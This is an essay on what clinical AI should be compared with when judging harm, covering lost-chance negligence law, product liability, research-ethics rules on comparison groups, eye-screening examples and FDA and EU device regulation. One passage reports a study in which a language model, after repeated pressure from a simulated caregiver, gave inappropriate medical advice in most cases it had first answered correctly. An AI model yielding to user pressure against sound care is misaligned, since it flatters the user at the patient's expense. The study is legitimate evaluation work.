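Each patient with the treatable cancer had an 80% chance of surviving if treated promptly. Courts treat a probability above one half as a certainty, so the families of all 80 patients who die can recover full damages, including 20 whose relatives would have died anyway. Each patient with the dangerous cancer would probably have died even if treated promptly, so none of the 90 families recovers any damages, although the delay killed 30 people.

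The House of Lords confronted this result in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). A doctor had negligently dismissed a lump under Malcolm Gregg's arm that turned out to be a lymphoma. The nine-month delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. Gregg lost his claim by three votes to two, because he probably wouldn't have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

Lord Nicholls, dissenting, thought it "irrational and indefensible" to compensate a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery but not one who loses a 45% chance. He would have treated the lost chance as the damage and accepted that statistics about other patients might be the only way to value it. Lord Hoffmann replied that every disease has a definite course, even if nobody knows what it is. He relied on an earlier case about a boy who broke his hip falling out of a tree. The hospital took five days to find the fracture,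 and there was a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. The court held that the boy had lost nothing, since the fall had probably ruined the joint already. Lord Hoffmann also thought that paying for lost chances would have enormous consequences for insurers and the National Health Service, and that Parliament should decide.

Hoffmann's view assumes that there is a fact about what would have happened to each patient. Wingårdh doubts this in his objection to counterfactual accounts of harm. Even if there is such a fact, nobody can discover it, so the rule still leaves 30 deaths in the table without compensation.

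Some US states do allow claims for a lost chance, and according to The ALI Adviser, the new restatement has a section on them. A common method multiplies the full value of the claim by the chance lost. If that value is $1 million, each family in the second column would get $300,000 for the drop from 40% to 10%. The total for 90 families would be $27 million, close to the $30 million that would compensate 30 deaths in full.

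A regulator shouldn't adopt the all-or-nothing rule when it assesses an AI system. A tool that delayed diagnosis of usually fatal cancers could cause hundreds of deaths without any patient being able to prove causation in an English court. The regulator can estimate how many people across a whole population die because of the delay, even though nobody can say which patients they are.

### What to compare the AI itself with

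These rules are for judging people, and courts have had little chance to apply them to AI. In Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), a malpractice insurance executive said that no documented US case had yet centered on AI. When a doctor follows a program's bad advice, a court can ask whether she was negligent to follow it, but it is less obvious how the court should judge the program.

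Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, argue that no comparator works. They imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her hospital tells her to use an AI system for chest pain, and she believes it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% chance that her patient has condition A, so she starts the treatment for A. The patient actually has condition E, one of several to which the system gave a combined 11% chance, and the treatment is dangerous for people with E. Holm and colleagues think doctors who over-rely on a good system like this usually aren't negligent. If so, the patient can get compensation only by showing that someone else was at fault, perhaps the hospital or the developer, or by suing the AI system itself, if the law ever allowed that.

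They argue that the comparator in such a suit couldn't be a doctor. Hospitals adopt AI knowing that it works by a different logic from a person's. An error that would be obvious to a doctor needn't be obvious to a program, which has no mind and can't be inattentive, so phrases like "should have known" are at best metaphors when applied to a program.

Comparing a clinical AI with another AI system doesn't work either, in their view. There may be only one or two systems for a given task, and even if there are more, two equally good systems can make errors on different patients. Suppose two systems each recognize 97% of 1,000 patients with a dangerous cancer, so each misses 30, but only 10 patients are missed by both. If a system is negligent whenever the other would have caught the cancer, each is negligent 20 times, though they are equally accurate. With ten such systems on the market, at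 least one would nearly always have been right, so almost every error would count as negligent.

Holm and colleagues use this argument against legal scholar Ryan Abbott's proposal to judge computers against a "reasonable computer." Both systems in the example are reasonable, so the standard doesn't help the patients they miss. Holm and colleagues make an exception for a hospital that keeps an obsolete system when a better one is affordable, but in that case the hospital is at fault.

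A program can't be careless, but assessors don't have to find carelessness to assess harm. They can compare the program's output with what a competent clinician would have done for the same patient, much as courts compare a doctor's conduct with a common standard instead of examining her psychology. A patient whose scan shows an obvious tumor suffers the same harm whether a person or a program missed it. The remaining objection is that this comparison picks out errors that look bad to humans and gives a system no credit for getting right the cases that humans find hard. That is a good reason not to use the comparison alone when choosing between systems.

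Holm and colleagues prefer a no-fault scheme, which compensates a patient if treatment had an unexpected and harmful outcome. New Zealand's scheme covers injuries that aren't a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's underlying health. The comparison is then with the ordinary course of treatment instead of with a competent clinician. A no-fault scheme would spare the patient with condition E a lawsuit, but it costs more, and critics say it weakens the incentive to be careful.

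### Judging the AI as a product

Product liability also doesn't require the claimant to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and caused the injury. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if it is less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect." Holm and colleagues see several obstacles for patients. Courts may not regard software on its own as a product, and a producer has a defense if scientific knowledge at the time wouldn't have allowed it to discover the defect. Errors alone also don't make an AI system defective. Holm and colleagues think a claim is more promising when the errors are systematic, as when a system often misclassifies one kind of patient.

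The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, removes the first obstacle by defining software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The old rules still cover earlier products. A court can presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive still judges products by the safety people are entitled to expect, and a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. The directive doesn't change negligence law, and the EU has withdrawn the separate AI Liability Directive it had planned for claims based on fault.

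The expected-safety test doesn't specify a comparator, so a court has to choose one. If a system reads scans in place of a radiologist, people could reasonably expect it to be at least as safe as a competent radiologist, which is the comparator that Holm and colleagues rejected. If an app is advertised as a rough guide to whether a mole needs attention, people might be entitled to expect much less.

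Many American courts instead compare the product with a safer version of itself, asking whether the maker could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. Suppose a skin cancer app misses 20 of every 100 melanomas on dark skin because its developer trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. Suppose also that spending $200,000 on more pictures of dark skin would have cut the misses to 10. A court could find the app defective even if the local dermatologists miss 25. If no affordable change would have helped, the app might pass this test even if the dermatologists miss only five.

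## The case for comparing with the best available care

A tool can be as good as a competent clinician and still leave patients with worse care than they could have had. Suppose a clinic's family doctors recognize 70 of every 100 cases of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and an AI tool would recognize 80. For the same money, dermatologists in another city would look at photographs of patients' skin within a day and recognize 92. If the clinic buys the tool, 10 more of every 100 patients with melanoma get a prompt diagnosis than before, and a competent family doctor might have missed every melanoma that the tool misses. But 12 more go undiagnosed than if the clinic had paid the dermatologists.

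People who favor comparing clinical AI with the best available care think that falling short of care that is known to be better and within reach is itself a harm. A defender of usual care could answer that those 12 patients are no worse off than they would have been. That is true only if the clinic would otherwise have changed nothing, which is the clinic's own choice.

Weak comparators also make weak tools look safe, especially where care is worst. If a clinic's family doctors recognized only 30 melanomas, a tool that recognized 40 would pass the comparison, and the vendor would have little reason to offer the clinic a better one.

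### What research ethics requires

Researchers who run a trial decide what care the comparison group gets, so research ethics has rules about it. The best-known rule is in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), a statement of principles for medical research that dates from 1964. Researchers must test a new intervention against "the best proven intervention(s)," with two exceptions. If no proven intervention exists, the comparison group can get a placebo or nothing. Researchers can also use a placebo, no intervention or an intervention other than the best proven one if they have compelling methodological reasons, meaning they couldn't otherwise find out whether the new intervention works or is safe. Even then, participants must not face additional risk of serious or irreversible harm from going without the best proven intervention.

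The 2013 version of that exception covered interventions "less effective" than the best one. The 2024 text covers any intervention "other than" the best, which includes one that works equally well but has worse side effects. In screening, the equivalent might be a test that finds just as much disease but sends many healthy people to the hospital needlessly.

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has a similar guideline, which explicitly covers diagnosis as well as treatment. It requires an "established effective intervention" for the comparison group, which doesn't have to be the best one if professionals recognize it as reasonable. Researchers can withhold it only for compelling scientific reasons, and only if participants face at most a minor increase above minimal risk. CIOMS defines minimal risk by the daily life of an average healthy person, so a committee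 can't approve a more dangerous trial for poor people on the ground that their lives are already dangerous.

These rules matter for AI that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Blindness is irreversible, so a trial that left its comparison group unscreened for years would be hard to justify, even for very good scientific reasons.

The rules apply less directly to a hospital assessing a tool it already uses, because the hospital isn't assigning anyone to a comparison group. It can compare the tool on paper with the best care without giving any patient worse care. But the idea still applies that people who could provide better care can't excuse themselves by saying that patients weren't getting it anyway.

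### The HIV trials of the 1990s

In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about what to do when the participants' country can't afford the best intervention. Steel describes the dispute in *International Research Ethics*, a lecture from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Untreated pregnant women with HIV pass the virus to between 15% and 45% of their babies. A course of the drug AZT known as the 076 regimen reduced that to less than 5%. But it cost about $800 per mother, in countries that spent an average of $8 per person on health care (London, 2001, *Equipoise and International Human-Subjects Research*). Mothers also had to stop breastfeeding, which was impractical where clean water was scarce. Researchers therefore tested a shorter, cheaper course, which they expected to work less well than 076, and gave the comparison group a placebo.

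In *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Angell (1997) argued that the comparison group in placebo-controlled trials of preventive treatment for pregnant women with HIV should have received the best known treatment. The directors of the trials' sponsors, the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had defended the placebo. They pointed out that pregnant women with HIV at the trial sites normally got no preventive treatment, and argued that a placebo would give the quickest clear answer.

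London thinks Angell's argument would rule out too much research. It relies on equipoise, the requirement that experts be uncertain which of the treatments in a trial is better. Angell wanted to compare the short course with 076, but there was good reason to expect the short course to be worse, and a later study in Thailand appeared to confirm it. Researchers running her trial would therefore have knowingly given some women the inferior treatment. On Angell's reading of equipoise, researchers can test a cheap treatment only if it might be as good as the best one, in which case they can test it in a rich country, so nobody could look for a treatment that is affordable but imperfect.

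London wants researchers to look instead for the most effective care that a population could practically achieve and maintain. They would still be looking for the best care, but they would take account of budgets and water supplies.

### One eye-screening program under three readings

Steel describes three interpretations of what the comparison group should get: the best care in the world, the care the local system has promised or ought to provide, and the care patients there actually get. Assessments of the same AI program can differ greatly depending on which interpretation is used.

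A hypothetical clinic has no ophthalmologist and 1,000 diabetic patients, 100 of whom have retinopathy that needs treatment. A nurse photographs every patient's eyes, and an autonomous AI system decides who should go to the eye hospital. It finds 85 of the 100. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Reading | Comparator | Patients found, out of 100 | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
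| Best in the world | Yearly examination by an ophthalmologist | 95 | 10 fewer |
| Promised locally | Yearly photographs read by trained nurses, as in the health ministry's plan | 80 | 5 more |
| Actually received | A trip to the city when sight begins to fail | 10 | 75 more |

If the comparator is the care patients get, a tool that found only 15 of the 100 would also pass. Steel notes the objection that this care may itself be unacceptable. For example, in a trial that began in Mumbai in 1997, health workers screened some women for cervical cancer with a cheap acetic acid test, while a comparison group got no screening. Researchers followed the women until the end of 2015 and counted deaths from the disease. Srinivasan, Loff and colleagues (2016), in *Researchers’ First Duty Is to the Participants*, object that many studies had already confirmed the test's efficacy. A test can find disease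 without reducing deaths, so researchers still had something to learn from the trial, but the unscreened women bore the risk of undetected disease.

The seemingly sensible compromise of comparing with what the local system has promised requires a definition of that promise, and Steel lists several. In 1999, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, proposed the care that a country tries to provide nationally. In 2000, UNAIDS, the UN's HIV program, proposed the highest level of care attainable in the country. Suppose ophthalmologists in the capital could read the clinic's photographs remotely and find 92 of the 100. The AI program would then do better than the ministry's plan but worse than the best attainable care, so the result would depend on which definition was used.

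Steel suggests asking what a fair process for setting health priorities would choose, even if the country has no such process. In most poor countries, such a process would probably not have chosen the 076 regimen, which cost more than ten times the yearly health budget per person. Steel concludes that researchers can give a comparison group less than the world's best care if participants get appropriate local care by default, the research meets local health needs, the science requires the weaker comparator, and local communities are involved.

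### The fear of a lower tier of care

In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked 14 US experts, including ophthalmologists, ethicists and patient advocates, to consider a real trial of autonomous AI for detecting retinopathy in young people with diabetes. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers anonymous surveys, sees the combined results and then discusses them. At least 80% of the ten experts who answered the second survey agreed that judging the tool's clinical value first requires comparing it with the care an ophthalmologist would give.

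Panelists worried that AI could create or reinforce a lower tier of care, where patients get only software while those in well-funded health systems see specialists. A cheap tool could lower the quality of care along with its cost. Assessments that compare AI with usual care in poor clinics can't detect this problem, because each clinic's program looks like an improvement even as the gap between rich and poor patients becomes permanent.

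One panelist pointed out that developers had tested the retinopathy tool against a standard based on what later happened to patients, and that it was more accurate than a human clinician. So the software, rather than an ophthalmologist, may be the best available care for detecting this one disease. But an ophthalmologist can look for several eye conditions in the same examination, while a tool of this kind may look for only one.

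The panel's final recommendations also differ slightly from its survey answers. They call for comparing AI with current clinical practice, which is a much weaker comparator than an ophthalmologist in a clinic that doesn't have one. In the invented program, the AI finds 75 more patients than current practice does, but ten fewer than an ophthalmologist would. The panelists agreed that trial reports should explain the reference standard and how it relates to the care patients would otherwise get, so that readers could at least see which comparison the researchers had made.

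Most of the panel thought an evaluation should also consider whether patients can get treatment after a positive result. Suppose the eye hospital can treat only 40 of the clinic's patients. Screening by either the AI or a visiting ophthalmologist would then lead to 40 treatments, even though the AI misses ten patients whom the ophthalmologist would find. With the best care, all 95 patients whom an ophthalmologist found would get treatment, which is 55 more. The AI's misses account for ten of those 55 and the shortage of treatment for the other 45.

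Fourteen Americans can't settle what patients elsewhere are owed, and Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply internationally.

### Building an ideal from expert judgment

Eye screening is unusual because researchers can check a reading against what later happens to the eye. For most medical advice, researchers who want to compare AI with ideal care have to define that ideal from clinical guidelines or by asking experts.

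In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 450 cases about children, older adults and animals, based on guidelines and professional reference works. Each case had a "reference action" that the source supported and a worse alternative. A second model checked that the source supported the reference action for that patient. A third judged the advice that AI systems gave, and also accepted other well-established options. Two medical trainees independently reviewed 60 of the conversations.

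When a simulated caregiver kept asking for the worse alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange in 70.2% of the cases it had first answered appropriately. In one case, it offered a parent unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still objecting to it. This is a poor record compared with the guideline. But the guideline does not show how pediatricians respond when an anxious parent asks five times in a row, and some would presumably give in as well.

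Expert ratings have a different problem, which is that experts disagree. In the audit *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (November 2026) replayed 300 patient cases step by step. At each step, an AI system had to choose tests and treatments using only the evidence available by then. Raters scored the potential harm of each decision from 0 to 3, and a decision that scored 2 or more counted as potentially unsafe. The raters knew the patient's final diagnosis, so they were given rules to limit hindsight. For example, they weren't to penalize a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

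An automated judge, itself a language model, scored every decision. For a sample of cases, three people with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision independently, and the median of their scores became the reference rating. Senior physicians settled the wider disagreements. The automated judge rated 50.0% of these decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the clinical reference standard. Even when the judge rated the potential harm as severe, the clinicians gave a lower rating 71% of the time.

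The two also disagreed about which decisions were unsafe. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, calculated as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so it is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it was 0.21. Since the judge flagged half of all decisions, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.21 means that the two agreed on about 60%. Out of 1,000 decisions, the judge would flag 500, and the clinicians would confirm only about 170 of them. They would also flag about 65 that the judge had passed.

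The clinicians didn't agree well with each other either. In a pilot study, ten of them rated the same 50 errors, and their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was only 0.16 for whether an error carried moderate or severe potential harm. If they had called half the errors harmful, two clinicians picked at random would have agreed about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was hard to reach because all 50 decisions had already been identified as errors, so few were obviously harmless.

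Taking the median hides some of this disagreement. Scores of 1, 1 and 2 make a decision acceptable, while 1, 2 and 2 make it potentially unsafe, so a one-point difference in one clinician's score can change the result. Senior physicians reviewed decisions only when harm scores were at least two points apart or when someone disputed a critical treatment or discharge, so they did not see most of these borderline cases. Requiring all three raters to agree, as NOHARM does for severe errors, would flag fewer decisions than taking the median.

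Unstable ratings distort a comparison with ideal care more than a comparison with a group of real doctors. Suppose clinicians would rate 30% of unaided doctors' decisions potentially unsafe. The AI systems do better by clinicians' ratings, at 23.5%. If the automated judge rated both groups, its strictness would raise both figures, and the AI might still do better. But ideal care has no unsafe decisions by definition, so the judge's strictness would raise only the AI's figure. A rating of "50% unsafe" may therefore reflect the judge's strictness as much as the software's safety.

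### Patients who will never see a specialist

The most serious objection to comparing with the best available care is that it can block tools that would help people who have no prospect of seeing a specialist. If a regulator rejected the hypothetical eye-screening program because an ophthalmologist would find ten more patients, 75 people the program would have found would go undiagnosed.

If "best available" means the best in the world, the objection succeeds, because an ophthalmologist who will never come can't help anyone at the clinic. But the original argument was about care within reach. London's comparator is the best care that a population could practically attain, which excludes the missing ophthalmologist but includes doctors in the capital who could read the photographs remotely, if the ministry could afford to pay them.

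A regulator can also find that a program falls short without banning it. It could allow the program for two years, publish the shortfall of seven patients compared with remote reading, and make renewal depend on closing the gap. Steel argues similarly about the HIV trials that second-best interventions can be essential in the short term, and that work on them can continue alongside efforts to fix the underlying inequalities.

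Cost is also a weaker reason to use second-best software than it was to use a second-best AZT regimen. The 076 regimen cost another $800 for each mother treated, but a developer with a good eye-screening model can usually supply it to one more clinic for little more than it would cost to supply a worse model. Cameras, nurses and eye surgery remain expensive, and a poor clinic may have to make do with less of them. But if a vendor keeps its better model for richer customers, the clinic's patients miss out on care they could have had.

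The difficulty is deciding who should judge what care is attainable. A health ministry that doesn't want to pay for remote reading can call it unaffordable, and the care the ministry already provides then counts as the best attainable. An outside body could check the claim against the ministry's budget and what countries with similar incomes offer.

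## The case for a fixed target or an earlier device

A regulator that leaves care out of the comparison does not have to decide what care is attainable. It can instead check whether a device reaches a preset accuracy, or whether the device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. In Europe's looser version, the manufacturer compares its device with published evidence of good practice. None of these approaches requires a live comparison with clinicians.

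The best reason for doing without a clinician comparison group is that clinicians vary so much. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, cite three studies in which ophthalmologists examined eyes for diabetic retinopathy and found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. An AI system that found 60% would do much better than the first two groups and worse than the third, so a company's result could depend on whom it had recruited. With a fixed target, companies can be held to the same standard even if their trials are years apart. The test is also quick. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people in seven months and didn't have to wait to see whose eyesight got worse.

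### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, most software that processes medical images is in the middle class, whether or not it uses AI. To sell such a device, the maker usually files a 510(k) notification. The maker names a predicate (a similar device already legally on the market) and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it in intended use, design, performance, safety and other respects. The maker also has to meet any special requirements for that type of device. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* describes substantial equivalence as being at least as safe and effective as the predicate. A new kind of device with no predicate can use a separate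 route called De Novo, and can then serve as a predicate for later devices.

Comparing a new device with a predicate makes sense if somebody tested the first device well, because later companies don't have to prove the same thing again. But the predicate may never have been compared with unaided clinicians. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. They relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which weren't AI. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers products for intensive care, and 24 of the 27 US devices it includes came through the 510(k) route. Most differed from their predicates in fairly small ways, such as an improved algorithm, but three had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of scan.

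Small losses can also add up over successive devices. Suppose a first device finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, and each of five successors finds one fewer than its own predicate. Each successor is required to be at least as effective as its predicate, but a test on a few hundred scans can't reliably detect so small a difference. The fifth successor finds 85. If unaided radiologists find 88, the first device was better than they are and the last is worse, though no company ever made the comparison. Five generations could pass quickly, because the predicates that companies reused in 2024 had typically been on the market for only 1.4 years.

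*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that measures plaque in the heart's arteries, concludes that clearance certifies a device's equivalence to an earlier device, not its clinical benefit. It reports that 97.1% of AI devices (apparently counting only those for cardiology) were cleared through the 510(k) route, and that high-quality trials supported only 3.2%.

### A preset target for an eye-screening system

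IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, had no predicate. The FDA authorized it in 2018 based on a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorized in any field of medicine.

The trial took place in ten US primary care practices, with diabetic patients who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed eyes got four hours of training, then took two pictures of each eye. The software checked the quality and prompted staff to take more pictures if necessary. If three attempts failed, the staff widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again. The system then reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy, a category that includes swelling at the center of the retina. At that level, US ophthalmologists recommend an evaluation for treatment instead of a yearly check.

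To establish who had the disease, the investigators had certified photographers take stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images. Three experienced readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded these pictures without seeing the AI's results, and the majority grade served as the reference standard. The trial had no comparison group of eye doctors.

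Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

| Measure | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8%–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3%–92.7%) |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its targets. Both estimates were above the targets, but the formal test was whether the results could rule out lower figures than these. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true value could be below the 85% target.

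Missing data also affect whether the system passes. Forty patients had no complete reference grading, and if the AI was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity was 80.7%. The system also couldn't get usable pictures of 33 other patients, ten of whom had the disease. It correctly identified 173 of the 198 patients with disease in the main analysis, so if nobody had followed up those ten, it would have found 173 of 208, or 83%. On either assumption, the system passes at 75% but falls short of 85%.

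The investigators justify the targets by citing expected enrollment and regulatory requirements, and don't derive them from any group of clinicians' performance. Meeting the targets therefore doesn't show whether patients do better than they would have without the system. The targets also cover only one disease. The system gave a clear result to six people whose photographs showed a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had glaucoma. If a patient skips an eye examination because of a clear result, any harm from the missed glaucoma won't appear in the sensitivity figure.

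The two percentages also do not show how many people will be sent to the eye hospital needlessly, because that depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of patients in the trial had it, and at that rate roughly three in four referrals are correct. In a clinic where only 5% have it, the same system would correctly refer 44 of every 1,000 patients and needlessly refer 88, so only one referral in three would be correct. Studies of screening in live use are needed to show whether the people referred then get treatment.

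Later companies have still been able to reuse the approach. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of a rival system in more than 1,200 patients, again judged by expert readers at a reading center. IDx-DR's maker ran a new trial for a successor that works with a cheaper handheld camera. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, this camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. A comparison with the reading center can show how much accuracy is lost as a result, regardless of which ophthalmologists work nearby.

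### Europe's "state of the art"

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to patients, taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art." EU guidance from 2020 defines this as currently accepted good practice in technology and medicine, which needn't be the most advanced option. This standard is therefore lower than the best care in the world, but it can be much higher than usual care in a poor clinic.

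The manufacturer first reviews the literature on how clinicians diagnose or treat the condition and what the alternatives are. It uses this review to choose measures for judging whether the balance of benefit and risk is acceptable. It then collects evidence from its own device, or sometimes from a similar product, and argues that its device meets those measures. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a certification company called a notified body checks the argument. The manufacturer must keep the evaluation up to date after launch, so the standard should rise as medicine improves, whereas a fixed target of 85% stays the same until somebody changes it.

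The weakness of a fixed target is that the manufacturer chooses it. A company whose retinopathy system found 60% of cases could cite the studies in which ophthalmologists found about a third, and a skeptical reviewer could cite the one in which they found 73%. The company's patients may also differ from those in the studies. If the company tests its system on people with advanced disease, which is easier to see, the system can look better than the ophthalmologists in the studies even if it would do worse on the same patients. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't settle which target to use, since it requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" for high-risk systems without giving a figure.

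### What regulators now propose

A preset target suits IDx-DR because there are only two answers to score. Setting one is harder for a chatbot that can respond to any question in many ways. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change FDA policy.

In a passage quoted in DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus would represent the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice." The panel is closer to the competent clinician of negligence law, and the median clinician to the average clinician, so a device could pass one comparison and fail the other. The FDA also raises the choice between generalists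 and specialists, and suggests testing some devices by how well the clinician and device perform together. It has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it. In the UK, an independent commission made a similar proposal in September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorizations, under which new models would be used under close supervision until their performance was proven and monitored for as long as they were in use. The government has yet to respond.

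Regulators have good reason to want monitoring. In an earlier request for comments, the FDA acknowledged that tests on old records and static benchmarks don't predict how devices perform in live use, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Some manufacturers replied that their existing quality controls are enough.

But monitoring can also lack a comparator. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the methods under discussion, including repeating the benchmark periodically and watching for a decline in performance. These two methods compare the device only with its own past. If a tool has always missed more strokes than the doctors it replaced, its performance can stay steady while patients remain worse off. "Shadow deployment," in which the device runs in a real clinic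 without affecting care, is more informative because the regulator can compare its output with what the clinicians decided for the same patients.

Reports of adverse events are even harder to interpret. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports of cancers missed by one AI reader and 10 by another. The regulator can't compare the two without knowing how many scans each one read. If the first read 300,000 and the second 20,000, the first has the lower rate, with one report per 10,000 scans compared with one per 2,000. Even these rates don't show how many of the cancers a radiologist would have missed, and clinicians don't report every miss. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many UK clinicians don't know that the national reporting scheme, Yellow Card, covers AI devices. The FDA warns users of its database that they can't use the reports to calculate or compare rates of harm.

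### Should AI have to do better than clinicians?

A regulator setting a target has to decide whether matching clinicians is enough. One argument for a higher target is that AI errors repeat at scale. Two women interviewed in the Swedish study *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* made this point, saying that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does less damage than a systematic fault in software.

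Scale doesn't by itself raise a patient's risk, but it means a new fault does more harm. Suppose 10,000 cancers a year could be found on a country's scans. Radiologists miss 10% of them and an AI reader misses 8%, so the AI prevents 200 misses. Then a faulty update doubles the AI's miss rate for three months. It misses 400 cancers in that quarter and 600 in the rest of the year, for a total of 1,000, as many as radiologists would have missed. A regulator could require a lower miss rate in normal use to offset the harm from bad updates, or make sure that somebody notices such a fault within a week.

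Repeated runs of one AI are also more likely to make the same mistakes than two clinicians are. If two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers but often miss different ones, perhaps only 4% get past both. An AI that misses 8% gives the same answer when run again on the same scan, so 8% still get through. The AI is better than either radiologist but worse than the pair. This is mainly a reason to compare whole arrangements for reading scans, because an AI paired with a radiologist might miss fewer than 4%.

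The third argument concerns accountability. In a 2026 UK survey, 34% of people said they would hold the treating doctor responsible if AI missed something on a scan, more than would blame anyone else (King's Health Partners, 2026). Doctors' representatives fear that doctors will become a "liability sink," blamed for risks they can't manage, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. If patients have less chance of redress when software is wrong, it may seem fair to require fewer errors from it. But a stricter target wouldn't help the patients whom the software still fails, whereas a compensation scheme would.

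Surveys suggest that many people want AI held to a stricter standard than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* describes an informal poll at a Copenhagen radiology department about reading X-rays for knee arthritis. On average, 44 staff would accept errors in 11.3% of readings by people and 6.8% of readings by AI. These averages exclude one person who would have accepted 30% for people and 80% for AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Most of the Swedish women expected technology in health care to make no mistakes.

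Other patients seem to care less about who makes the error. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. The error rate and a second check mattered much more to them than whether a human or AI decided. In Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, 78 members of the UK public discussed regulation in workshops. They generally expected AI to achieve at least parity with the relevant clinician, meaning a real clinician who has enough time.

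The error rates people say they would tolerate may also rest on a mistaken idea of how well current tools perform. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* reports a German survey of 3,086 people about credit scoring and predictions of reoffending. Respondents underestimated how many errors the algorithms made, and they would accept even fewer than they had estimated. A regulator who adopted such a figure could reject tools that are better than any now in use.

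The main objection to a stricter bar is that it could delay patients' access to useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a version of this argument in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), which warns that poorly designed rules could have this effect. The Chamber's members have products to sell, but the IDx-DR trial shows that the concern can be justified. If the FDA had required the trial to rule out a sensitivity below 85%, the system would have failed. Even with a true sensitivity of 87%, the trial would have needed about 2,700 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to have an 85% chance of passing.

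Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes were getting the recommended eye examinations. If ophthalmologists examine 50 of every 100 people with undetected retinopathy and find between 33% and 73% of cases, they detect between 17 and 37. If only 60 of the 100 had their eyes photographed at a primary care visit, IDx-DR would detect about 52. The ophthalmologists' figures come from older studies of other patients, but the difference is large enough that some people would probably have lost their sight because of a long delay.

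The objection is weaker when a stricter bar would make developers improve their products sooner. Suppose that, of the same 10,000 cancers a year, radiologists miss 1,000 and a tool misses 900. A regulator requires the tool to miss no more than 500, and the developer achieves this in two years. If the developer would have improved the tool just as quickly without the rule, the delay leads to 200 more missed cancers. If the developer would otherwise have sold the weaker tool for five years, 4,500 cancers would have been missed in that time, compared with 3,500 under the strict rule (2,000 during the two-year delay and 1,500 in the next three years).

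## How a non-inferiority trial tests "no worse than current care"

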